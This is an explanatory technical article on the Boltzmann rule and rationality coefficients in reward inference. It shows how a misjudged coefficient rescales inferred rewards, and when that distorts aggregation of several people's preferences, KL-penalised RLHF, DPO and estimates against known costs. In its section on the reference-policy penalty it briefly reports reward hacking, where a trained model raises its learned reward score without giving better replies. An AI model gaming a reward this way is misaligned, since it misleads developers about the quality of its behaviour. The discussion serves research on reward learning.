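# Wrong rationality coefficients and the scale of inferred rewards

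## Inferring rewards from noisy choices

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, which gives each state, action or outcome a number for how much the person values it. When the behaviour is a sequence of actions, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that maximises reward.

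Economists did a version of this work long before it had its current name. In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden surveyed how people in the San Francisco Bay Area travelled, estimated what mattered to them in a trip, and used the estimates to forecast demand for BART, a new railway. By his account in Access Magazine, BART was officially forecast to carry about 15% of work trips, his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. So a model can predict behaviour well while getting some of the underlying preferences wrong.

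Suppose a commuter can drive to work on the motorway or on a road along the river, and over ten working days she takes the river road eight times. This record alone doesn't establish whether she prefers the river road, or how strongly. If she never makes mistakes, she must like the two roads equally, since she chose each at least once. If she sometimes misjudges the traffic, she may like the river road a great deal and have taken the motorway twice by mistake. If she drives from habit without comparing the roads, the ten trips carry no information about her preferences.

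Any method of reward inference therefore needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. They point out that even when the model is right, several reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so some ambiguity remains. They report that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. One assumes perfect optimality, and the other two allow for mistakes and build on a formula called the Boltzmann rule.

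### The Boltzmann rule

The idea behind the rule is that people make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. For a single choice among options c with rewards r(c), the probability of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows towards infinity all the probability moves to the best option.

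Divide the probability of option A by that of option B. The denominators cancel, and taking the natural logarithm gives

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β × (r(A) − r(B)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A against B. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the log-odds, because only the difference between the rewards matters. The table shows the choice between two options whose rewards differ by 1 (own calculation from the rule).

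| β | Odds for the better option | Probability of choosing it | Average reward lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

Inference runs the formula backwards. The commuter's odds for the river road are 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. An analyst who assumes β = 1 concludes that the river road is worth 1.39 more to her than the motorway. (With β = 2 the answer would be 0.69, a halving that is often only a change of units.)

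An analyst can also keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it by Bayes' rule after each choice, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) does. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally likely at the start: the river road is better by 1, or the motorway is. One trip along the river raises the probability of the first candidate to 73% if the analyst assumes β = 1, and to 99.3% if the analyst assumes β = 5 (own calculation). The assumed coefficient therefore determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. As β approaches infinity, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must have at least as much reward as every alternative.

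Jeon and colleagues also extended the rule to more kinds of behaviour. Their method needs a set of options that the person could have chosen, which may be only implicit, and a mapping from each option to what a robot would then do. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the analyst can read the act as a preference for the robot stopping there over carrying on. The rule applies most directly to comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs and picks one. For two options, the Boltzmann rule is known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model. This is the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour.

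### Choices that lead to further choices

A commute is really a series of decisions, each of which affects the ones that come after. The standard description has these parts:

- A state s is the situation at one moment, such as the junction where the commuter has stopped.
- An action a is something she can do there, such as turning left. The action and chance together determine the next state.
- A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.
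- A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value.
- The return is the sum of all discounted rewards along the way, and the expected return of a policy is the average of this sum over chance and over the policy's own randomness.

The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly from then on. It satisfies the recursion

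Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′.

There are two common ways to extend the Boltzmann rule to this setting. One, softmax over Q*, replaces the reward in the single-choice rule with Q*, so that π(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)). Skalse and Abate reserve the name "Boltzmann-rational" for this policy. It is a little odd because the person errs at this junction but weighs the roads as if she would never err again.

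The soft-optimal policy, also called the maximum causal entropy policy, comes from a changed objective. It maximises expected return plus a bonus at every step, equal to 1/β times the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is −Σ π log π, a measure of randomness that is zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. The solution is again a softmax, but over a different value:

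Q_soft(s, a) = E[ r + γ (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_soft(s′, a′)) ].

This recursion differs from the one for Q* only in that a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a "soft" maximum. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the true maximum, and it grows with the number of good options.

The difference between the two models can reverse which option an analyst infers is better. Suppose the commuter is at a fork, with β = 1 and no discounting. The left road has a single continuation, worth 1. The right road leads to a junction with three onward roads, each worth 0.8. Under softmax over Q*, she turns left 55% of the time. The soft value of turning right is 0.8 + log 3, or about 1.9, so under the soft-optimal policy she turns left only 29% of the time. If she turns right on 71% of days, an analyst who assumes softmax over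 Q* will infer that turning right is worth 0.9 more than turning left, while one who assumes the soft-optimal model will infer that each right-hand road is worth 0.2 less than the left road (own calculation).

It is not obvious which of the two policies describes people better. Skalse and Abate defend the soft-optimal policy with the example of a train journey. One route is direct, and another is slightly faster if the traveller catches every connection. A person who knows her own limits may well take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this because it favours plans that leave several good ways to continue. The two policies agree when only one decision remains, and they converge as β goes to infinity.

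Jeon and colleagues model a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) object that nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next, so they model demonstrations action by action, with soft values.

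### A warning about names

Researchers use the word "temperature" in two opposite senses. In the older sense, which comes from physics, the temperature is 1/β, so a higher temperature means more randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the word this way, while Skalse and Abate use it for β itself. If two options differ in reward by 1, a person with a "temperature" of 5 chooses the better one 55% of the time in the older sense and 99% of the time in the other. Economists who work on games often call β the precision, and transport modellers call it the scale parameter. Here, β is the multiplier in the exponent and the temperature is 1/β.

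### Where the rule comes from

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), an axiom stating that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options should not depend on what other options are available. If the commuter takes the river road four times as often as the motorway, opening a third road may draw trips from both but should leave the ratio at four to one. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, the axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose in proportion to the weights. The Boltzmann rule requires the further assumption that the weight is an exponential function of value.

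The Boltzmann formula can also be derived from errors of perception. Suppose a person sees each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks best. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used to model the largest of many random values), the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. 1/β is then the spread of the errors. Train (2009), in *Logit*, credits this result to Marley and the converse to McFadden, who proved in 1974 that the formula requires errors of this kind. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails for someone who misjudges the same junction every morning.

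Jeon and colleagues give a third derivation, from maximum entropy. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by at most ε on average. Of the choice distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the condition. β is the multiplier on the constraint, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. The last column of the table above lists these shortfalls. For example, a person who loses 0.27 per choice on average, with a gap of 1, has β = 1.

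The most complete axiomatic treatment is recent. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from the usual axioms of expected utility for events outside the person's control and adds two kinds of axiom for her own choices. The first is IIA in a stronger form: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. The second is monotonicity, so that better actions are more likely. Write ψ(d) for the ratio when the difference is d. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third, which gives

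ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, and the Boltzmann rule follows.

Pitis also applies IIA to values. The probability of an action may depend only on how much value the person would lose if that action were no longer available. This implies the entropy bonus and the log-sum-exp recursion, so the theorem leads to the soft-optimal policy rather than softmax over Q*. Pitis concedes that the value axiom is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it.

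The theorem requires at least three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the value difference satisfies IIA, so IIA alone does not imply the exponential form for pairwise comparisons, the typical data of RLHF. IIA itself also fails when some options are near-copies of one another. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of a single answer. The Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9%. The fork in the road above has a milder version of this problem, because how strongly the rule favors the right-hand side depends on whether the analyst counts its onward roads as three options or one. A known remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options and applies the rule first between groups and then within them.

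Pitis also offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent ought to choose. They describe people only as well as IIA does. An experiment can test this by keeping two options fixed, adding or removing others, and checking whether the ratio of the two options' choice probabilities changes.

### How researchers set β

None of these derivations supplies a value for β, as Pitis says explicitly, and researchers mostly choose one by convention. Ghosal and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Their examples include the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, which became a model for RLHF. Other work fixed β at a constant, often chosen heuristically, and used it for every type of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how Christiano's team did allow for error in another way, by assuming that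 a labeller follows the rule 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

Researchers still often fix the coefficient in advance. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* sets the temperature to 1 "as is standard", on the grounds that the data cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) treats β as known and equal to 1 without loss of generality, though an appendix considers people whose individual coefficients are unknown. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to supply β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) is an exception. It describes a single fixed β as the standard approach, but varies β between comparisons according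 to how reliable each is likely to be.

Transport modellers have the same convention and are perhaps more careful about it. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, recommends setting the parameter to 1 and estimating everything else, but warns that the parameter still exists even if the data cannot identify it, and that this matters once someone applies the model in a specific context. A value of β also means little without the units of reward. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by measuring utility in multiples of a fixed number of tokens across all its games. If the commuter's β is 0.1 when her rewards are measured in minutes saved, it is 6 when they are measured in hours saved, although her behaviour is the same.

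## When a wrong coefficient only rescales the reward

Under the Boltzmann rule, choice probabilities depend on β and the rewards only through their product. A commuter with β = 2 and a reward gap of 1 between two roads chooses each road with the same probability as a commuter with β = 1 and a gap of 2, so no number of observed trips can distinguish them. An analyst who assumes the wrong β can therefore still fit the behaviour perfectly by inferring rewards on a different scale.

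### A single choice

Suppose the person's true coefficient is β, the analyst assumes β̂, and the analyst has seen enough choices to know the probabilities exactly. The analyst now looks for rewards r̂ that reproduce those probabilities. Two sets of rewards give the same Boltzmann probabilities only if their exponents differ by the same amount k for every option:

β̂ r̂(c) = β r(c) + k.

Dividing by β̂ gives

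r̂(c) = (β/β̂) r(c) + constant.

The constant cancels in every comparison, so each inferred gap is β/β̂ times the true gap. If β = 2 and the true gap is 1, the log-odds are 2, and the commuter takes the better road 88% of the time. An analyst who assumes β̂ = 1 infers a gap of 2, and one who assumes β̂ = 5 infers a gap of 0.4.

Overestimating her rationality therefore makes her preferences look weaker. An analyst who thinks she chooses carefully can only explain why she takes the worse road on 12% of days by concluding that the roads are nearly equally good. If β̂ = ∞, the ratio β/β̂ is zero and so is the inferred gap.

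When β̂ is finite, the factor β/β̂ is positive, so the inferred rewards preserve the order of the options and the ratios between the gaps in their rewards. If β = 2 and three roads have true rewards 0, 1 and 3, the analyst with β̂ = 5 infers 0, 0.4 and 1.2. The third road is still three times as far above the first as the second is.

Rescaling the reward doesn't change choices under uncertainty either. Suppose a car can take the second road for certain, or gamble on a route that has a 30% chance of being the third road and is otherwise the first. The gamble's expected reward is 0.9 on the true scale and 0.36 on the inferred scale, compared with 1 and 0.4 for the second road (own calculation). A car that maximises expected reward takes the second road on either scale, so its regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward, is zero.

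The analyst cannot recover the absolute strength of the preferences, because the record is consistent both with a commuter who cares a lot and chooses carelessly and with one who cares a little and chooses carefully.

### Several steps

The same argument works for softmax over Q*. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every Q* by c, because a positive factor can be taken outside both the average and the maximum in the recursion for Q*. If the analyst uses rewards β/β̂ times the true ones, β̂ times the new Q* equals β times the original Q*, so the policy is the same in every state.

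In a single choice, the analyst could also add a constant to all the rewards. With several steps, the analyst could change the rewards in more ways. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two kinds of change that leave both the softmax policy and the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

- Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole journey these terms cancel, apart from −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.
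- S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward fixed. If the river road has a jam on half of all days, the commuter's choices reveal only the average of a jammed trip and a clear one.

These two ambiguities are there even when β̂ is exactly right. A wrong β̂ adds the factor β/β̂ and nothing else.

The soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α = 1/β. Multiplying both the rewards and α by c multiplies the whole objective by c, so the same policy remains optimal. An analyst who assumes the weight α̂ can therefore fit the behaviour with rewards α̂/α times the true ones, a factor that again equals β/β̂.

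The earlier fork in the road has one left-hand road worth 1 and three right-hand roads worth 0.8 each. At β = 1 the commuter turns left on 29% of days, so her log-odds for turning right are 0.90. An analyst who assumes β̂ = 2 should be able to match this behavior by halving all the rewards, to 0.5 and 0.4. The soft value of turning right is then 0.4 + ½ log 3, or about 0.95, which is 0.45 more than the value of the left road. Multiplying this difference by β̂ = 2 gives the same log-odds of 0.90 (own calculation).

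### An entropy weight that ignores β

The check works because β appears both in the choice between left and right and in the value of the junction, where it sets the size of the entropy bonus. Skalse and Abate use one weight α in both places in their long 2024 paper. If the weight in the value stays fixed while β varies, the rescaling argument fails.

The definition that Ghosal and colleagues print for demonstrations has this problem. They make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β Q_soft), but define the value of a state as

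V_soft(s) = E[ Q_soft(s, a) − log π(a | s) ].

This definition gives the entropy a weight of 1 for every β. The consistent definition would replace log π with (1/β) log π. The two agree when β = 1 but generally differ otherwise.

The disagreement can be large. For the same commuter, who turns left on 29% of days, the table shows how much more each right-hand road appears to be worth than the left road (own calculation). The true difference is −0.20.

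| Assumed β̂ | Entropy weight 1/β̂ | Entropy weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.65 |

With the consistent weight, the inferred difference is always β/β̂ times the true one. With the fixed weight, underestimating β by half reverses the preference, and overestimating it makes the preference look stronger instead of weaker. The fixed weight also makes the junction worth 0.8 + log 3, or about 1.9, at every value of β, because the three right-hand roads tie. As β grows, which should mean that the commuter chooses better, the model predicts that she will turn right every day, towards roads worth 0.8, when she could take a road worth 1.

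This may only be a mistake in the printed formula, since the equation alone doesn't show how the team's code computes the values. Their formulas for comparisons and emergency stops contain β and the reward only as a product, so neither has the problem. But for demonstrations it matters which version a program uses, because with the fixed weight, a wrong β̂ would not simply rescale the inferred reward, even with unlimited data from a soft-optimal person.

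### Predicting with the same wrong coefficient

An analyst often infers a reward function to predict what the person will do next. A wrong β̂ does not affect this prediction if the analyst uses the same β̂ to infer and to predict. The prediction depends on β̂ × r̂, and the inferred r̂ makes this product equal to β × r, up to a constant.

Suppose the city opens a third road, and the analyst can work out its reward from its length and scenery, using weights inferred from earlier trips. The true rewards are 1 for the river road, 0 for the motorway and 0.5 for the new road, and β is 2. The commuter will take the three roads on 67%, 9% and 24% of days. If the analyst assumed β̂ = 5, the inferred rewards are 0.4, 0 and 0.2. Multiplying these by 5 gives the true exponents of 2, 0 and 1, so the forecast is correct (own calculation).

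Predictions go wrong when someone uses the inferred reward with a different coefficient from the one used to infer it. The table uses the two roads again, with a true reward gap of 1 and β = 2, so the correct prediction is 88%. Each row is a value of β̂ used for inference, and each column is a value used afterwards for prediction (own calculation).

| β̂ used to infer | Predict with 1 | Predict with 2 | Predict with 5 |
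|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 60% | 69% | 88% |

All the entries on the diagonal are right, because they use the same β̂ to infer the rewards and to make the prediction. Even predicting with the true value of 2 gives the wrong answer if the rewards were inferred with a different β̂. A reward function inferred this way is therefore incomplete without its β̂, which sets the scale of the rewards.

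This also explains why transport modellers can set the scale parameter to 1 and still forecast well. They need the people in the forecast to be as noisy as the people in the survey, but they don't need to know how noisy that is. If the noise changes by a known factor, they can adjust the forecast. Suppose a navigation app doubles the commuter's β from 2 to 4. The analyst who assumed 5 can double that to 10 and correctly forecast that she takes the better of the two roads 98% of the time.

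A change in the environment is harder to handle. If the city clears most of the jams from the river road, a forecast needs separate rewards for a jammed trip and a clear one, but the commuter's past choices revealed only their average. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred with either the softmax or the soft-optimal model is not guaranteed to give the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change. Using the correct β would not remove this problem, because their result holds even for a perfectly specified model.

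### The robustness theorems

Skalse and Abate formalized the rescaling argument as theorems. They write f for the behavioural model that the algorithm assumes, and g for the way the person actually turns rewards into behaviour. If R is the true reward function, the algorithm learns from the policy g(R) and, with unlimited data, infers some reward function R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R.

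The definition also requires that f and g differ, and that f would lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one if f were correct. Finally, f must be able to produce every policy that g can produce, so that the algorithm is never given behaviour that is impossible under its assumptions.

Whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on the standard, and Skalse and Abate use two. The weaker one requires only that the functions have the same optimal policies, while the stronger one requires that they rank all policies in the same order. In their plain-language summary, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) explain that the weaker standard should be enough for anyone who can compute an optimal policy. In most complex environments nobody can, so it matters how the reward function ranks the imperfect policies that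 are within reach.

They prove that two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. The robustness results under the stronger standard follow quickly:

- The Boltzmann-rational model (softmax over Q*) is robust to any misspecification of β, and to no other misspecification.
- The maximum causal entropy model is robust to any misspecification of the entropy weight, and to no other misspecification.

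The proof of the first result is short. Any reward function with the right ordering is the true one multiplied by some c, plus changes that don't affect behaviour. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the policy as multiplying β by c. So the misspecifications that preserve the ordering are exactly the Boltzmann models with another value of β. The proof for the entropy weight has the same structure. (As printed, it multiplies the weight by c where it should divide, but the new weight is positive either way and the theorem stands.)

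The theorems also let β depend on the whole reward function, so they allow for a person who is more careful when more is at stake. But for any given reward function, β must be the same in every state.

Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to a wrong β but to no other misspecification. Under the weaker standard, it is robust to any way of choosing that gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest. An analyst who needs only the best policy can therefore be wrong about the exponential form as well as about β. The commuter at the fork falls outside even this wider class, because she turns right on 71% of days although the left road is better.

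Both standards ignore scale by construction. Under the definition, inferring a reward function a million times too large is not an error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far an inferred reward function is from the true one, using a distance that also ignores scale. This distance is computed by removing the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution, dividing each reward function by its own size, and taking half the ordinary distance between the results. It ranges from 0, when the two functions order all policies the same way, to 1. Any wrong β or entropy weight gives a distance of exactly 0.

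Skalse and Abate have a good reason for dividing by size. The ordinary distance between a reward function and a large multiple of it can be huge, even though the two agree on every decision. A tiny reward function is also close to its opposite, even though they disagree on every decision. This reason is persuasive if the reward function will only be used to rank policies. Skalse and Abate say in the long 2024 paper that how much ambiguity matters depends on the use. The theorems give no assurance for a use that needs the absolute strength of a preference.

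The theorems also assume unlimited data, a limitation noted in both 2023 texts. Estimating a policy from a sample of choices always involves some error, and the 2024 paper on sensitivity proves that, for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Both standard models are continuous, so this result applies to them.

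This can happen when preferences are weak. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.01, a person picks the better option 50.25% of the time. With the opposite preference, they pick that same option 49.75% of the time. The two reward functions are as far apart as the distance allows, yet an analyst would need about 160,000 choices for the expected lead over an even split to reach two standard errors (own calculation).

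### Conditions for pure rescaling

A wrong β̂ changes only the units of the reward when four conditions hold together.

1. The person really is Boltzmann-rational, in the sense that the analyst assumes. Someone who uses a different rule may have no β at all, and the ratio β/β̂ then has no meaning. For example, extensive behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the behaviour of such people does not in general contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. The analyst also needs the right discount factor and transition probabilities, for which the standard models have no comparable robustness.

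2. One β applies throughout. Suppose the commuter chooses roads with β = 2 and restaurants, in a hurry, with β = 0.5. The true gap is 1 between the roads and 2 between the restaurants. An analyst who assumes β̂ = 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 1, and concludes that she cares more about the road than about dinner (own calculation). The same can happen when an analyst combines several kinds of feedback. In one simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the person had a β of 0.1 when giving demonstrations and 10 when making comparisons. Under a common default of 1, the same true preference would look a hundred times stronger in the comparisons than in consistently modelled demonstrations.

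3. The data are unlimited. This condition is a little subtler than it looks. An analyst who simply picks the rewards that fit best gets exact rescaling from any record in which those rewards are finite, because the fit depends only on β̂ × r̂. Eight river trips out of ten give a gap of 1.39/β̂ for every β̂. Sampling error may make this estimate poor, but the error is the same for every β̂ apart from the units. A Bayesian analyst is in a different position. A prior which holds that gaps above 1 are rare, for instance, has a scale of its own, and with ten trips it will pull differently on an estimate of 1.39 than on one of 0.28. Only as the trips accumulate does the influence of such a prior fade.

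4. The reward is free to take any scale. Skalse and Abate state that their results carry over when the analyst considers only some reward functions, but this needs a qualification. It is true of rewards that are weighted sums of features with unrestricted weights, because every rescaled copy of such a reward is also available. Suppose instead that the analyst allows only gaps of 1 and −1. With β̂ = 1 the model can produce choice probabilities of 73% and 27%, but a person with β = 2 chooses the better option 88% of the time. The model cannot reproduce this behaviour, so one of the requirements in their own definition fails. The scale is also not free if part of the reward comes in known units, such as a fare in dollars, and then a wrong β̂ can distort how the other parts compare with it.

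## When something else fixes the units of the reward

A reward function on the wrong scale does no harm as long as everything else in the decision is on the same scale. It causes problems when someone adds it to, or weighs it against, a quantity that isn't also scaled by β/β̂, such as a bridge toll.

### Adding up several people's rewards

Suppose the commuter shares a car with a neighbour. She prefers the river road by 1 and chooses with β = 3. He prefers the motorway by 1.5 and chooses with β = 1. Their true gaps add up to 0.5 in favour of the motorway.

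When they drive alone, she takes the river road on 95% of days and he takes the motorway on 82%. An analyst who assumes β̂ = 1 for both infers a reward gap of 3 in favour of the river road for her and 1.5 in favour of the motorway for him, and so sends their shared car along the river road. The pair loses 0.5 units of reward on every trip (own calculation).

Another shared value of β̂ wouldn't help, because it would multiply both inferred gaps by the same factor. The analyst needs the ratio between the two people's coefficients. If the two people were equally noisy, the analyst would choose the right road with any finite β̂. In this example, the choice would also be right if her β were less than 1.5 times his.

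*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) includes a procedure of this kind, which estimates a reward function for each person and then combines them. Developers of language models more often fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when everybody has the same β. In its example, 70% of users like an option by 1 and the other 30% dislike it by a larger amount M. If M is 10, the option's average value is −2.3, but users still choose it 51% of the time, so the pooled model gives it a positive reward (own calculation from the paper's set-up). Raising M further barely changes the 51%, because the minority already rejects the option nearly every time.

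Aouad and colleagues also prove, more generally, that when options' features differ by normally distributed amounts, the pooled estimate is proportional to a weighted average of the users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user chooses the first option. A user who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while one who picks the same option 99% of the time has a weight of 0.01. Pooling therefore gives too little weight to people who are consistent because they care a lot, but fitting each person separately gives too much weight to people who are consistent because their β is high.

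Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which chooses rewards solely to agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible. It recovers the order of the average preferences if users' preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 70–30 example, where preferences aren't symmetric and most choices favour the harmful option.

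Some loss is unavoidable when each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that all users share one β. They prove that for any method there are populations in which the best achievable average value exceeds the method's own by a factor of at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

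This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5 (own calculation from the formula). The worst case is worse when people choose more carefully, because a nearly certain choice reveals which option someone prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

All these calculations assume that a gap of 1 means the same amount for the commuter as for her neighbour. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a planner who sees only the order of each person's preferences can have several equally valid objectives for the group, one for each choice of utility unit. Boltzmann choices also give information about the strength of each person's preferences, but only in units of that person's own noise. Knowing everyone's β would not provide a common unit, because β has a value only once someone has chosen that unit.

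### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

In RLHF, developers usually start from a trained language model, called the reference policy, and maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is a weight α times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so rescaling the reward doesn't change it.

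For a single reply y, the best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/α).

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the multi-step version, which replaces r with an action value but still divides it by α. Training on an inferred reward that is β/β̂ times the true one changes the exponent to (β/β̂) r/α. This produces the same policy as training on the true reward with a penalty weight of α β̂/β.

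The table shows a choice between two replies that the reference policy produces equally often. The true reward gap is 1 and the intended α is 0.5 (own calculation).

| β/β̂ | Inferred gap | Effective penalty weight | Probability of the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.125 | 99.97% |

The better reply ranks higher in every row. Overestimating the labellers' rationality keeps the trained model too close to the reference policy, and underestimating it moves the model too far away.

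Moving too far is probably the more dangerous error. A learned reward is only an estimate, and a model can raise its score without producing better replies, a failure known as reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned score, but the model's replies won more comparisons. Lowering a ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. This is roughly what the formula predicts, although a ceiling also changes the shape of the reward, which a wrong β̂ would not.

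The same thing happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives DPO's reward as β₀ log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, where β₀ is the penalty weight. DPO also assumes noise of a fixed size. If the labellers have rationality coefficient β and the fit is perfect, DPO produces the policy that would be optimal for the true reward with a penalty weight of β₀/β (own calculation). More consistent labellers therefore push the model further from its starting point, even if their preferences are no stronger.

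How much this matters depends on how the developers chose the weight. If they tried several weights with the finished reward model and kept the one that worked best, they have already compensated for β/β̂ without knowing it. If they copied the weight from a project whose labellers were more consistent or less consistent than their own, they haven't. If they limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it, the scale of the reward doesn't matter, because the policy with the highest expected reward within a fixed KL divergence of the reference is the same for any positive multiple of the reward. Gölz and colleagues analyse RLHF with this kind of limit.

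### A cost in known units

A fixed quantity can also be part of the inference itself. Suppose the commuter can pay a toll c to cross a bridge that saves her time worth b, and the analyst knows the toll but not the benefit. Her log-odds for the bridge are β(b − c). The analyst divides them by β̂ and adds the toll back, which gives the estimate

b̂ = c + (β/β̂)(b − c).

The wrong coefficient rescales only the net benefit, so the estimated benefit is no longer a fixed multiple of the true one. With a toll of c = 1, a benefit of b = 3 and β = 1, she crosses on 88% of days. An analyst who assumes β̂ = 4 infers a benefit of 1 + 2/4 = 1.5. The error does no harm at the current toll, because 1.5 is still more than 1. If the toll rises to 2, a car acting on the estimate avoids the bridge and loses a net benefit of 1 on each trip.

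Underestimating her rationality causes the opposite mistake. With β̂ = 0.5 the estimate is 5, so the car would pay a toll of 4 for a benefit of 3. As β̂ grows towards infinity, the inferred net benefit shrinks to zero and the estimate approaches the toll (own calculation).

Forecasts also fail, even if the analyst uses the same β̂ to infer and to predict. At a toll of 2, the commuter's true log-odds are 1, so she crosses on 73% of days. The analyst with β̂ = 4 predicts log-odds of 4 × (1.5 − 2) = −2, or crossings on 12% of days.

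The same failure lets the analyst find the mistake. Once the toll has changed, the analyst can see from the record that one extra unit of cost lowered her log-odds by 1, so β must be 1 and the benefit must be 3. A known cost can thus identify β only if it varies.

Khorasani and colleagues prove a general version of this for comparisons between replies to a prompt. Their model subtracts a known margin from each reward gap, then divides by the size of the noise. The margins fix the noise scale unless each reply can be assigned a number so that every margin is the difference between the numbers of the two replies compared. With one toll this is possible (1 for the bridge and 0 for the free road), so β stays free. With two tolls on the same bridge, the difference would have to be both 1 and 2, so β is fixed. The scale is also fixed if A against B, B against C and A against C all have a margin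 of 1, because no three numbers match those margins.

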